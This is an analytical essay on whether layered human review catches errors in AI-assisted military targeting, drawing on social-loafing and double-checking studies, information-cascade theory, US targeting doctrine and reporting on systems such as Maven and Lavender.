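The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed, so the experiment could measure checks but not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. Some participants worked alone and some with a partner. Of those with a partner, one group was told that only the team's performance would count, and the other expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

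Participants who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer failures. Their combined performance as pairs was no better than one person's. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than one person.

A second reviewer can still help when each person finds 25 percent fewer failures than they would alone. If a person working alone finds 80 percent of the failures and each member of a pair finds 60 percent, the pair finds 84 percent, provided their misses are unrelated. With the same 25 percent loss, the gain falls to zero when a person working alone would find about 89 percent, and above that the pair does worse than one person. The same amount of loafing therefore does more damage when individuals are good at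 the task, and military staffs presumably try to pick reviewers who are.

People with partners managed the full workload when they expected feedback and thought their own results would be visible. The feedback was to come only after the session, so it could not have taught them to check better during that time. This makes it unlikely that they had otherwise checked less because they were confused or overloaded.

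Giving such feedback to people who review strikes is harder. An experimenter knows which of the machine's reports were false and can score each participant, but a targeting staff may not know this. A commander could still tell reviewers how many of the 40 archive images each of them had opened. This would reward opening images, which is useful only if reviewers also pay attention to what is in them.

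### Whether people felt less responsible

After the 2016 experiment, participants rated their agreement with statements about each task on a four-point scale. The median rating for "I was solely responsible" on the monitoring task was 4 among people working alone and 1.5 among people with a partner. So the participants with partners knew they were sharing the job, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they reported feeling.

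This weakens the claim that people check less because responsibility is diffused, if "diffused" means that each person feels less responsible. The participants may have thought a second check unnecessary, as Karau and Williams's account would predict. One diligent person can verify a chamber completely, so someone who believes their partner is diligent can feel answerable for the result and still expect it to be fine.

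The ratings are weak evidence about how responsible people felt, though, because people gave them from memory after the task, the groups were small, and few people like to admit that they did not feel responsible for a job they had agreed to do. A modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Checking can drop a good deal without a visible change in these ratings, but feelings may still have played a part.

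The classic bystander experiment has the same gap. Darley and Latané claimed in their abstract that the presence of others reduced feelings of personal responsibility, but they measured how many students reported the seizure and how fast. Afterwards they gave the students a list of 15 thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who believed that others were listening remembered being aware of them but thought it had made no difference to what they did. Those who never left the room were not indifferent either. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right.

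Skitka's questionnaire linked a sense of off-loading responsibility to more errors. This gives some support to the idea that feelings matter, but the questionnaire was about relying on a machine, not a colleague.

People may check less because their effort goes unseen or because they feel less responsible. Both explanations predict that individual feedback will help, since a person who expects a score has a reason to make the effort and is also more personally answerable. The effect of feedback therefore can't show which explanation is right. An experiment could separate them by naming one partner as the person who answers for the team's misses, without scoring anyone's checks. If that alone restored checking, the feeling of responsibility would be the likelier cause.

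A commander who asks the reviewers of a plan whether they feel responsible for it will probably hear that they all do, but will learn very little about whether any of them opened the archive.

### A robot as the partner

Cymek and colleagues (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot arm called Panda. Their 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a person looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other double-checked boards after the robot had supposedly marked the defects. The researchers had scripted the marks, which were complete for the first 240 images but left out five defects in the last 80.

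On average, people working alone found 4.2 of these five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered about 90 percent of each board and spent the same time on it, roughly 11 seconds per image by the end. Both also said they had worked hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that people with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. Similarly, some pilots in an earlier study looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

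If that is right, computer logs can show that an officer opened the image for pairing 23, but not that the officer noticed the ambulances in it.

The evidence is thin. The reported p value of .029 fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about .07. The experiment also had no group with a human partner, so it can't show whether people treated the robot as a colleague or trusted it as a machine. In an earlier experiment that the researchers describe, people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot, and the number of bags and mistakes did not differ. Participants who worked with the robot tended to report making the least effort.

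Another explanation, unrelated to partners, is the low-prevalence effect. People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes this as a known problem in breast-cancer screening and baggage inspection. For 240 images, the people working with the robot had seen no defects that it failed to mark, while the people working alone had been finding defects throughout. The first group may have missed the last five defects because it had stopped expecting unmarked ones. Reviewers of a plan that is 97.5 percent sound are in the same situation, whether or not anyone else is checking.

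In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers say they expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Their reasoning is reasonable, since laboratory participants know they are being watched, which should make loafing harder to detect. But this is only an expectation, and Cymek says testing it would require studying skilled workers in real workplaces.

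### A follow-up that found no loafing

Cymek's 2024 paper also includes an experiment in which partners did not loaf. Sixty participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a team of two, which was again simulated. Neither partner could see the other's marks, and only the team's result would count, as in 2016. Partners spent as long on each image as people working alone and searched about as much of it. People working alone found about 40 percent of the targets, while pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two people working separately. Pairs also averaged more false alarms, 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6.

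This task differed from the chemical plant task in ways that could matter. Participants had no other job to do at the same time. The targets were also hard to find, so a second search was clearly worth making, whereas in the chemical plant one person could verify a chamber completely. Competing work can't be the whole explanation, because Cymek describes an earlier experiment with several simultaneous jobs that also found no loafing when partners worked one after the other without seeing each other's verdicts. Perhaps people relax more when they know a partner is looking at the same thing at the same time. With about 20 people in each group, chance could also account for some of the difference.

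Cymek is an author of the 2016, 2018 and 2023 studies as well as the 2024 experiment, so the 2024 experiment is not an independent replication. Together these studies suggest that two analysts are most likely to check less when they review the same plan at the same time, with other work waiting and no record of what each has done.

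## What happens when a reviewer can see that others have already approved?

Staff officers mostly review a plan one after another, so a later reviewer usually knows that earlier ones approved it. A check is independent, or blind, if the checker doesn't know what the machine or anyone else concluded, and primed if the checker has already seen or heard another reviewer's answer. In the approval chain Joshi outlined, nearly every check after the first is primed.

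Researchers have studied this mostly by having two people make the same check in turn, as two analysts might each ask whether pairing 23 is really an army workshop. The participants were students, inspectors and nurses, not targeting staff.

### One checker after another

In 2022 Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, who had run the chemical plant experiment together, compared people who checked in turn with people who worked alone. Second checkers put in substantially less effort when they could see the first checker's verdict, though the pairs still did better than one person. When the second checker could not see the verdict, neither partner reduced their effort, and the pairs' combined results were close to perfect.

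No other experiment gives stronger evidence for layered review, because the pairs kept an advantage even in the arrangement that encouraged loafing. The likely reason is that only one of the two people could rely on the other's verdict. Suppose someone working alone catches 80 percent of errors. If the first checker still does so and the second slackens and catches only 30 percent of what is left, the pair catches 86 percent. If both kept working and their misses were unrelated, they would catch 96 percent. In this invented example, seeing the verdict removes most of the second person's contribution, but the pair never does worse than the first checker alone. In the experiments where partners checked side by side, both could slacken, leaving no one checking at full effort.

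The argument holds only if the second checker cannot cancel the first one's objection and the first checker does not relax because somebody else will look later. The first condition is doubtful on a staff where the later reviewer often has the higher rank.

### Inspectors of nuclear waste canisters

In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) tested whether a first checker works differently when expecting a second. Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it, here with ultrasound on a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel. The 29 participants, mostly trainee inspectors, searched the same 20 images twice for marks strong enough to report and measured each one. They believed they were working alone one time and that a partner would do the task after them the other time. Either way, they missed about one of 37 marks on average. They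 measured five marks wrongly when they thought they were alone and six when they expected a second inspector, and the difference was not significant.

The first inspector did not visibly slacken, which agrees with Cymek and Manzey. The test was weak, though. With 29 people, it could have detected a moderate drop in performance but probably not a small one. Anyone who finds 36 of 37 marks could also ease off a little without missing more. And because the same people did the task under both instructions, they may have worked the same way both times, as Bertović points out.

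In a second experiment, 55 people checked another inspector's report, in which Bertović had planted 13 errors: three missing marks, eight wrong measurements and two marks that should not have been there. She told about half of the checkers that the inspector had long experience, expecting them to loaf more, but they didn't. Both groups found missing marks and removed false ones, so the checked report was better than the original.

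Bertović thinks the planted errors kept her instruction from working. About a third of the inspector's work was wrong, the checkers noticed, and most of them rated their own performance above his. People who see a partner doing badly on a task they care about often work harder to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation. The experiment had no group working alone for comparison, so it can't show whether these checkers worked harder than usual.

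The checkers improved the report in every respect except the measurements. On average, it contained as many wrong sizes after the check as before, either because the checkers left them alone or because they added about as many as they corrected. Pairing 23 is more like a wrong size than a missing mark, since there is a building at the coordinates but the record describes it wrongly. The comparison is loose, because measuring the marks was fiddly work in unfamiliar software.

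An earlier experiment that Bertović describes is closer to the targeting case. Conte and Jacobs (1997) asked students to check transcripts containing 12 errors, either alone or before or after another person or a computer. Students made more errors when they believed that the other checker was highly reliable. Together, the two experiments suggest that people set their effort by how good the previous checker seems to be. If 39 of 40 pairings in a plan are sound, a reviewer has little reason to work harder. Experienced inspectors may trust their colleagues in the same way. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66 percent of inspectors thought it unlikely that they would find something another inspector had missed.

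### Checking apart and checking together

Two people can also check together and talk as they go. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) compared this with independent checking in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. Their 198 participants worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route in a simulated rail network. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who collaborated. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

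The experiment suggests that the same two people catch more if they look separately, which a staff could try without hiring anybody. It does not show that either arrangement beats one person, since everyone worked in a pair.

The researchers also varied the kind of checking, and people were more accurate when they only had to match one item against another than when they had to analyze and combine information. Confirming that a strike plan and the database give the same description is a matching task, and pairing 23 passes it. To find the clinic, a reviewer has to consider the date of the database entry together with the recent image and work out what they imply.

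### The second signature in hospitals

Checks are not always independent, even where rules require it. German nuclear standards, for example, require the plant's inspector and an outside inspector to carry out manual ultrasonic tests separately, but an expert on the country's Reactor Safety Commission told Bertović that plants do not always ensure this. Practitioners in other industries told her that the second checker is often a supervisor who reads only the report sheet.

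The best figures come from hospitals. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not have this information compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

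Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 (1.0 percent) got an independent check. Another 3,296 (92.5 percent) got a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer. The remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none. An auditor who counted only whether a second nurse had taken part would have found almost perfect compliance.

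Having a second nurse check these doses made no clear difference to errors. Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, reports raw rates of 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting errors of every severity. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The comparison included only 231 doses without a full check, so a modest benefit is still possible. Only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether independent checking works.

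For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses asked for one 416 times. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower with a check (the margin ran from 5 to 46 percent), and the errors were less serious. Nurses may pay more attention to a check that somebody chose to request, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful or had more time. The difference between the two results, 11 and 29 percent, could also easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3, calculated from the published margins). A commander should not conclude from them that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones fail.

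Other hospital evidence is mixed. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cite an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is a drop of more than a quarter, but the researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, one of those three found a benefit, one found none and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

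The time a double check takes is easier to measure. In the children's hospital, each one took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If a second look at a proposed strike took as long, the invented plan's 40 pairings would need a little over four hours, and the 1,000 recommendations that Maven can reportedly generate in an hour would need 107 hours. Checking a building against an image archive probably takes longer than checking a syringe, and a staff under that pressure would be tempted to do what the nurses did.

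*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that contained the error and did not notice it, and in the other 15 the check did not cover that step. The count may leave out errors that nurses corrected on the spot, so the checks may have caught some. Both failures could happen with pairing 23. A second analyst might never open the archive, or might open it and see an army workshop because the first analyst said it was one.

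*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why nurses work this way. One of the researchers, a pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England. Hospital rules called for independent second checks on most medicines, but nurses completed very few. In a typical primed check, one nurse held up a bottle and said what it was and how much she wanted, and the other said yes or no. The researchers call the process "performative at best". Nurses did it because it was the quickest way to get the two signatures they needed.

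The nurses' reasons included a shortage of staff and time, and many saw no point in repeating a check on a familiar medicine for a familiar patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true of a dose, and of a building in a target database. The six-year-old entry for pairing 23 was right when somebody wrote it, and an analyst who has approved the same workshop in three earlier plans has the same excuse for not looking again.

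One of the hospitals had tried to enforce the second check with barcode scanners. When the scanner got in the way, a nurse overrode it and signed by hand.

Nurses can know all this and still value the second check. Of the 274 cancer nurses whom Schwappach and colleagues surveyed in Switzerland, 94 percent were convinced that their unit's double-checking was beneficial. Yet 28 percent said it was often a superficial routine, and 45 percent said that two people sometimes made the same mistake. Fifteen percent admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30 percent said that some of their colleagues did. Ninety-five percent found it reassuring to know that a co-worker would check a dangerous drug they had prepared. That reassurance helps people who handle such drugs every day, but it might also lead a first checker to relax. Bertović's inspectors did not relax when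 they expected a second inspector, but they worked under that expectation for only an hour or so.

### Information cascades

A later reviewer may also look carefully, see something odd and approve anyway, perhaps with good reason. Each person can see what earlier people decided but not what they saw, and at some point the earlier decisions outweigh anything the next person is likely to find. Economists call the result an information cascade. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992.

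The invented plan can illustrate this with a few more invented numbers. One pairing in 40 is bad, and the reviewers know that. Reviewers who open the archive see something odd in 80 percent of bad pairings and 8 percent of sound ones, and they form their impressions independently. Every reviewer holds back a pairing that seems to have at least a 10 percent chance of being bad.

Before looking, the first reviewer has odds of 39 to 1 that a pairing is sound. Something odd is ten times as likely to appear in a bad pairing as in a sound one, so seeing it cuts the odds to 3.9 to 1. The chance that the pairing is bad is now about 20 percent, so the first reviewer holds the pairing back.

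If the first reviewer approves instead, the second can infer that the first saw nothing odd. Reviewers see nothing odd in 92 percent of sound pairings and 20 percent of bad ones, so the odds that the pairing is sound rise by a factor of 4.6, to about 179 to 1. If the second reviewer then sees something odd, the odds fall to 18 to 1, which means a 5 percent chance that the pairing is bad. That is below the limit, so the second reviewer approves.

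The second reviewer would therefore have approved whatever the archive showed, so their signature gives the third reviewer no information. The third is in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after that. Even though nobody has been lazy or careless, the plan can collect five signatures with only one real check, and a bad pairing gets through 20 percent of the time, just as it would with a single reviewer.

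A stricter limit delays the cascade. The table shows what a reviewer should believe after a given number of earlier approvals from people who would have stopped the pairing if they had seen something odd.

| Earlier approvals that were real checks | Chance the pairing is bad, before looking | Chance it is bad, after seeing something odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
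| 3 | 0.03% | 0.26% |

If reviewers held back everything with a 1 percent chance of being a clinic, the first three would all act on their own doubts, and the cascade would start with the fourth. Bad pairings would get through less than 1 percent of the time. But together the three reviewers would also hold back between eight and nine of the 39 sound pairings, compared with about three for a single reviewer, and a commander in a hurry may not accept that.

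Real reviewers probably do worse than the ones in this model, because it takes some thought to notice that an earlier reviewer approved without checking. A third reviewer who sees something odd but counts both earlier approvals as real checks will put the chance of a bad pairing at 1.2 percent, when it is really 5.3 percent.

Loafing also makes sense under the model, because a reviewer who will approve regardless of what the archive shows has no reason to open it. This may partly explain why the second checkers in Cymek and Manzey's experiment made less effort once they could see the first verdict, although nobody has tested that explanation on the experiment's data.

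A cascade suppresses slight doubts much more than strong ones. If a picture of ambulances at the door were a thousand times as likely at a clinic as at a workshop, a second reviewer who saw it should think it about 85 percent likely that the pairing was bad, despite the first approval. A vaguer sign, such as a car park too full for a workshop, would not outweigh that approval. The cascade would also be weaker if reviewers shared what they had looked at along with their verdicts. A second analyst who read that the first had not opened the archive would know that the approval was worth very little.

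People also go along with others for social reasons. Bertović cites Deutsch and Gerard, who in 1955 distinguished conforming because other people may know better from conforming because one wants their approval. Cascades involve only the first kind. Zhao and colleagues mention the second kind in hospitals, where junior nurses may hesitate to question what a senior has prepared. A captain who reviews a plan after a colonel has signed it could easily feel both pressures. The captain would feel less of either if the staff hid the colonel's verdict until the captain had reached one, but would still see the software's recommendation.

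## What do fires, intelligence and legal staff each check, and what do they miss together?

In most approval chains, each officer asks a different question about a target, unlike the captain and the colonel in a cascade, who ask the same one. This makes officers less tempted to copy each other, since a weaponeer can't learn which bomb to use from an intelligence analyst's approval. But it also means that many questions are answered by only one person.

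Two published American manuals describe how staffs should divide the work, but they are not evidence of what staffs do when busy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) covers operations that combine several services, and the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) covers the Army's own formations.

### Intelligence staff: what is the target?

Intelligence officers establish what a place or person is and why it matters to the enemy. For each possible target, analysts open an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information. They fill it from satellite images, intercepted signals, human sources and national agencies' databases. Analysts at other commands may write part of the folder, so the headquarters planning a strike can receive a description from people it has never dealt with.

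According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, analysts weigh ten factors when judging a target's value. Four concern how much the enemy depends on the target, such as how long it would take to rebuild, and six concern how easily an attack would disable it. For pairing 23, an analyst could fill in nearly all ten from the six-year-old entry. The exception is capacity, which covers present output as well as the maximum. An analyst who checked how many vehicles the workshop repaired last month would learn that it repaired none, but one in a hurry might copy the old figure.

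Vetting, in which agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is the step most likely to expose the mistake. The U.S. Army states that vetting does not cover compliance with the law of war. Validation comes later, when people decide whether the target fits the commander's guidance and whether striking it would be lawful.

In joint operations, vetting is optional. A commander asks for it when a target seems at high risk of being mischaracterized or may serve both military and civilian purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the risky cases. That is a good reason, but the commander has to judge the risk from the record, and the record for pairing 23 describes an army workshop with no civilian use. The outdated entry therefore makes the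 review that could correct it look unnecessary.

The agencies can object to a strike but cannot stop it, because their answers do not limit the commander's authority. The Joint Chiefs add that vetting is meant to clarify risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". This looks like a deliberate guard against diffusion of responsibility, because it prevents a commander from treating the agencies as joint owners of the decision. But it does not determine how answerable a commander feels after half a dozen agencies have raised no objection.

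The U.S. Army notes that its tactical units usually vet targets internally and informally, and that they usually lack the people and equipment to develop targets to the joint standard. A tactical unit may have minutes or hours to work on a target, while a joint headquarters may spend weeks or months. With internal vetting, the person who confirms what a building is may work a few desks from the person who proposed it as a target.

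The intelligence directorate of a joint staff also recommends targets for the list of approved strikes, maintains the no-strike list, and leads the intelligence assessment after a strike. If the building in pairing 23 collapses, the staff that called it a workshop will also judge whether the enemy has lost a workshop. The Joint Chiefs prefer this arrangement because it keeps expertise in one place, but it means that nobody new looks at the file, even after the strike.

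In practice, the intelligence staff can hold a target back by declining to move it to the list of candidates. Once it is on that list, they can only advise.

### Fires staff: how should the weapon hit it?

The weaponeer calculates which weapon, and how many, would produce the damage the commander wants. The calculation uses the target's size, shape and hardness, along with delivery details such as altitude and angle of fall. The target data come from the intelligence folder, and the weapons data come from the services' testing and modeling. For pairing 23, a weaponeer might measure the roof in last month's image without asking why there were ambulances at the edge of the frame.

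A weaponeer can end a particular pairing by finding that it won't work, but the commander can then ask for another weapon.

The fires staff usually also handles collateral damage estimation, in which trained and certified staff use a standard method to predict how much harm a particular weapon would do to civilians and civilian property near a target. If the estimate is too high, planners can look for a weapon or method that would do less harm. If it exceeds the limit set for the region, the decision goes up to the defense secretary or the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no commander should authorize a strike based on the estimate alone.

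The joint manual defines collateral damage as harm to people or objects unrelated to the intended target. For pairing 23, the estimate would therefore concentrate on the workshop's neighbors and any civilians the staff knew to be inside. It would leave out the patients, because nobody knows about them. A low estimate could do harm, because a commander who reads that a guided bomb would endanger few civilians may assume this includes people inside the building.

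The two fires checks, weaponeering and collateral damage estimation, are not always separate, either. In an example Army targeting cell described in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, one warrant officer oversees both. This makes sense because both require knowledge of what weapons do, but if that officer misreads the folder, both calculations may be wrong.

### The lawyer: would the strike be lawful?

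A commander's legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them, and advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the central legal test, the object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Expected civilian harm must also not be excessive in relation to that advantage. The lawyer relies on the intelligence staff for the target's identity and on another desk's collateral damage estimate for the expected harm.

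Those legal rules would deal with pairing 23 easily. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school or museum, which becomes a military objective while enemy troops occupy it and may stop being one when they leave. A lawyer who knew that the army had moved out and a clinic had moved in would object at once.

The test also gives the lawyer good reason to ask when anyone last looked at the building, since a legal opinion about present circumstances can't rest on a six-year-old description. Asking this is probably the best chance of catching the error after the intelligence staff have passed it. But the lawyer has no material of their own that would raise the suspicion, and also has 39 other pairings to review.

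Formally, the lawyer can only advise, but a firm objection probably has more influence than that suggests, because a commander who ignored it would be taking a serious personal risk. The joint manual also requires a commander to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be a lawful objective. That duty binds everyone, but it takes effect only once somebody notices that the target is not lawful.

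A lawyer's approval is also easy to misread. On an old recruiting page, *International Military Operations*, the U.S. Army JAG Corps told prospective Army lawyers that it "weighs all the evidence" before an enemy target is selected. Recruiting copy is not doctrine, and a lawyer may well ask searching questions about evidence. But an officer who took the phrase literally would assume that the lawyer had checked whether the building was still used as a workshop.

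### The staff for civilian matters, and the commander

A joint staff also has a civil-military operations directorate, which advises on protecting civilians and protected sites. Its officers, or a supporting civil affairs team, may know about a clinic from local people or aid organizations. They are the reviewers most likely to raise a fact missing from the target folder, but they too can only advise.

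The commander can stop any strike. Before approving the target list, the commander may get help from a targeting coordination board, which brings together the staff directorates and the forces that will carry out the strikes. The deputy commander often chairs it. Somebody on the board could mention the clinic, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the board to keep a broad view and leave tactical details alone. The sample agenda covers the past day's progress, the commander's intentions, and each force's plans before the target list. Staffs are supposed to have settled most problems with individual targets earlier.

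The board also sees less than the specialists saw. The full folders are too long for planners to use, so targeting staff condense each one into a brief, which can leave out details such as the age of an entry.

The Joint Chiefs also warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list may make the whole list ineffective. This is sensible advice for bridges over a river, for example, where leaving one standing may defeat the purpose. But it also gives a reviewer with a vague doubt about a workshop another reason to keep quiet.

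### Pairing 23 at each desk

The table follows the invented plan's outdated entry through a chain that works as the joint manual describes. Everyone does their job competently, and nobody opens the image archive.

| Reviewer | Source for what the building is | Conclusion about pairing 23 | Power to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | The six-year-old database entry | It is an army workshop | Can keep it off the candidate list |
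| National agencies | The command's folder and their own files | None, because nobody asks them | Can only advise |
| Weaponeer | The folder | A guided bomb suits the building | Can report that no weapon is suitable |
| Collateral damage analyst | The folder and the no-strike list | Few civilians are nearby | Can show that a higher authority must decide |
| Lawyer | The folder and the staff's briefing | A strike on an army workshop is lawful | Can only advise |
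| Commander | A summary of the work above | Approve | Can stop it |

The second column shows the problem. Each of the four people adds something of value, but the other three take the building's identity from the analyst, who took it from the same database the software used to propose the strike. A careful lawyer who compared the recommendation with the folder would find that they matched, and might feel reassured.

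Each conclusion after the first holds only if the building is still a workshop, but the signatures don't record that condition. To the commander, it therefore looks as if several people have confirmed the target.

Engineers call this kind of error a common-mode failure: several components fail together because they share a feature. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010), a thesis on how two-person crews of Apache attack helicopters back each other up, draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that backups are often less independent than their designers believe. Sagan's other two warnings also fit targeting staffs. A backup can hide failures by making up for them, so an intelligence staff may never learn of its mistakes if the lawyers quietly correct them. Organizations also tend to use the spare capacity for more output instead of keeping it in reserve. If Maven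 saves an analyst four hours, the analyst could use them to check old entries, but a commander may prefer another hundred targets.

Bakx found that the pilots did check on each other extensively, but she warned against trusting this blindly, partly because two people with the same training may share the same assumptions. The specialists on a targeting staff have roughly the opposite weakness. Their training differs widely, which should help one of them notice what another overlooks, but they learn about the target from the same folder, whereas two pilots can both look out of the window.

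The joint manual offers some chances to catch errors. Under the manual, intelligence agencies should get another opportunity to raise concerns when a good deal of time has passed since a target's validation. The U.S. Army also wants staffs to revisit vetting and validation when new intelligence arrives. Last month's satellite image is new intelligence, but it can prompt a review only if someone connects it with pairing 23. Missing that connection is a real danger. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the Minab school, Orenstein (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict demands learning and reform.

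### Accounts of review under load

A specialist with plenty of time might also ask what the building is used for now. Most of what the public knows about how much time reviewers have comes from interviews with officers, reporters and company executives, and none of it is based on measurement.

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first, came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen. He could see little of why the machine had picked them. This is one man's experience, relayed by a reporter, and it does not show how many of the targets were wrong. Accepting a possible target also does not order a strike, and weaponeers, lawyers and a commander may still have to review it.

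That last point is less reassuring than it seems, because if the later reviewers take the target's identity as given, the click may be the only check on it.

Manson also says that Maven could handle around 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. That is one every 17 seconds, day and night. If a cell of 20 people, like the 18th Airborne Corps's in its exercises, had ten on duty at any time, it could give each of 5,000 targets just under three minutes of one person's attention, or about 43 seconds at each of four desks.

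Real strikes come more slowly. At the 340 a day that Cameron Stanley reported for the Iran war, the same ten people would have about 42 minutes per target, or more than ten minutes at each desk. Central Command's staff is presumably larger than 20, and its officers probably reviewed many of the targets before the war began. The number of strikes therefore does not prove that reviewers were hurried. That depends on how many proposals they had to screen to arrive at those strikes, which none of these accounts gives.

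Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed in an interview rebroadcast by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning strikes on about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, planners for the second Gulf War spent more than a week of one person's time on each target. The planner in the Iran war, working 12 hours a day for 14 days, would have had about five minutes per target, less time than the nurses at the children's hospital took to double-check one dose.

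Sankar's company sells the software, and he was talking about planning, not review. Software can take over the data gathering without any loss of care. But people who spend six months assembling a target list also argue about it and remember odd facts, which one person working alone can't do. The formal reviewers therefore become more important just as they have more plans to review.

The most detailed testimony about review time comes from Israel. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, which the officers described as software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the person was a man, and added nothing but a stamp of approval. According to the interviews, this went on even though an earlier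 sample check had suggested the software was wrong about one time in ten.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The army and the officers disagree about what Lavender is, but they disagree less about the review, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they usually did. The children's hospital also required independent checks, and its nurses almost never did them. This makes the officers' account believable, but six anonymous officers cannot show how common the 20-second check was.

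Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told reporters that AI is "exponentially increasing" the pace at which commanders and their staffs must observe, decide and act, according to ABC 17 News. He did not say whether reviews had become worse, and little research could settle the question. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an Opinio Juris blog essay on AI targeting and the law of war, argues that existing tests of AI models reveal little about military staffs who work under time pressure and within a hierarchy. It adds that the tests do not adequately measure over-reliance or the gradual loss of skill among the people who use the models.

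### Warnings to Congress in September 2026

These worries reached Congress on September 16, 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass bills, held a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under people's control.

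A week after the hearing, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defense officials with concerns that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. The lawmakers belong to the opposition party, and they raised the link to faulty operations only as a possibility. By early November, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and two colleagues were still drawing up questions for Congress to ask officials, including how the military uses AI for targeting and what protections against civilian harm are in place (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026, *Questions for Congress*). It would also be useful to ask how often a reviewer outside the intelligence staff has sent a target back because of what the target was.

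### The case for specialists

This is not a reason for a commander to replace the specialists with four people who each check everything. Most officers could not apply the two-part legal test reliably, and a lawyer would probably miscalculate a bomb's effect on reinforced concrete. A chain of generalists might notice the clinic but approve an unlawful strike on something else.

Some of this knowledge has been hard to put into software. Manson told Democracy Now! that practiced drone screeners can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, sometimes from as few as three pixels. Maven's early algorithms could not make that distinction. A second reviewer without the screeners' experience would add little beyond a signature.

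Specialist reviewers should also be less prone to social loafing. A lawyer's contribution is unique and bears the lawyer's name, and a lawyer who skips the legal review can't expect the weaponeer to do it. Most experiments on loafing gave partners the same task, so they can't show how large this advantage is. The advantage also applies only to questions that someone is responsible for. The intelligence staff are responsible for establishing what the building is used for today, and everyone else can reasonably assume that they have done so.

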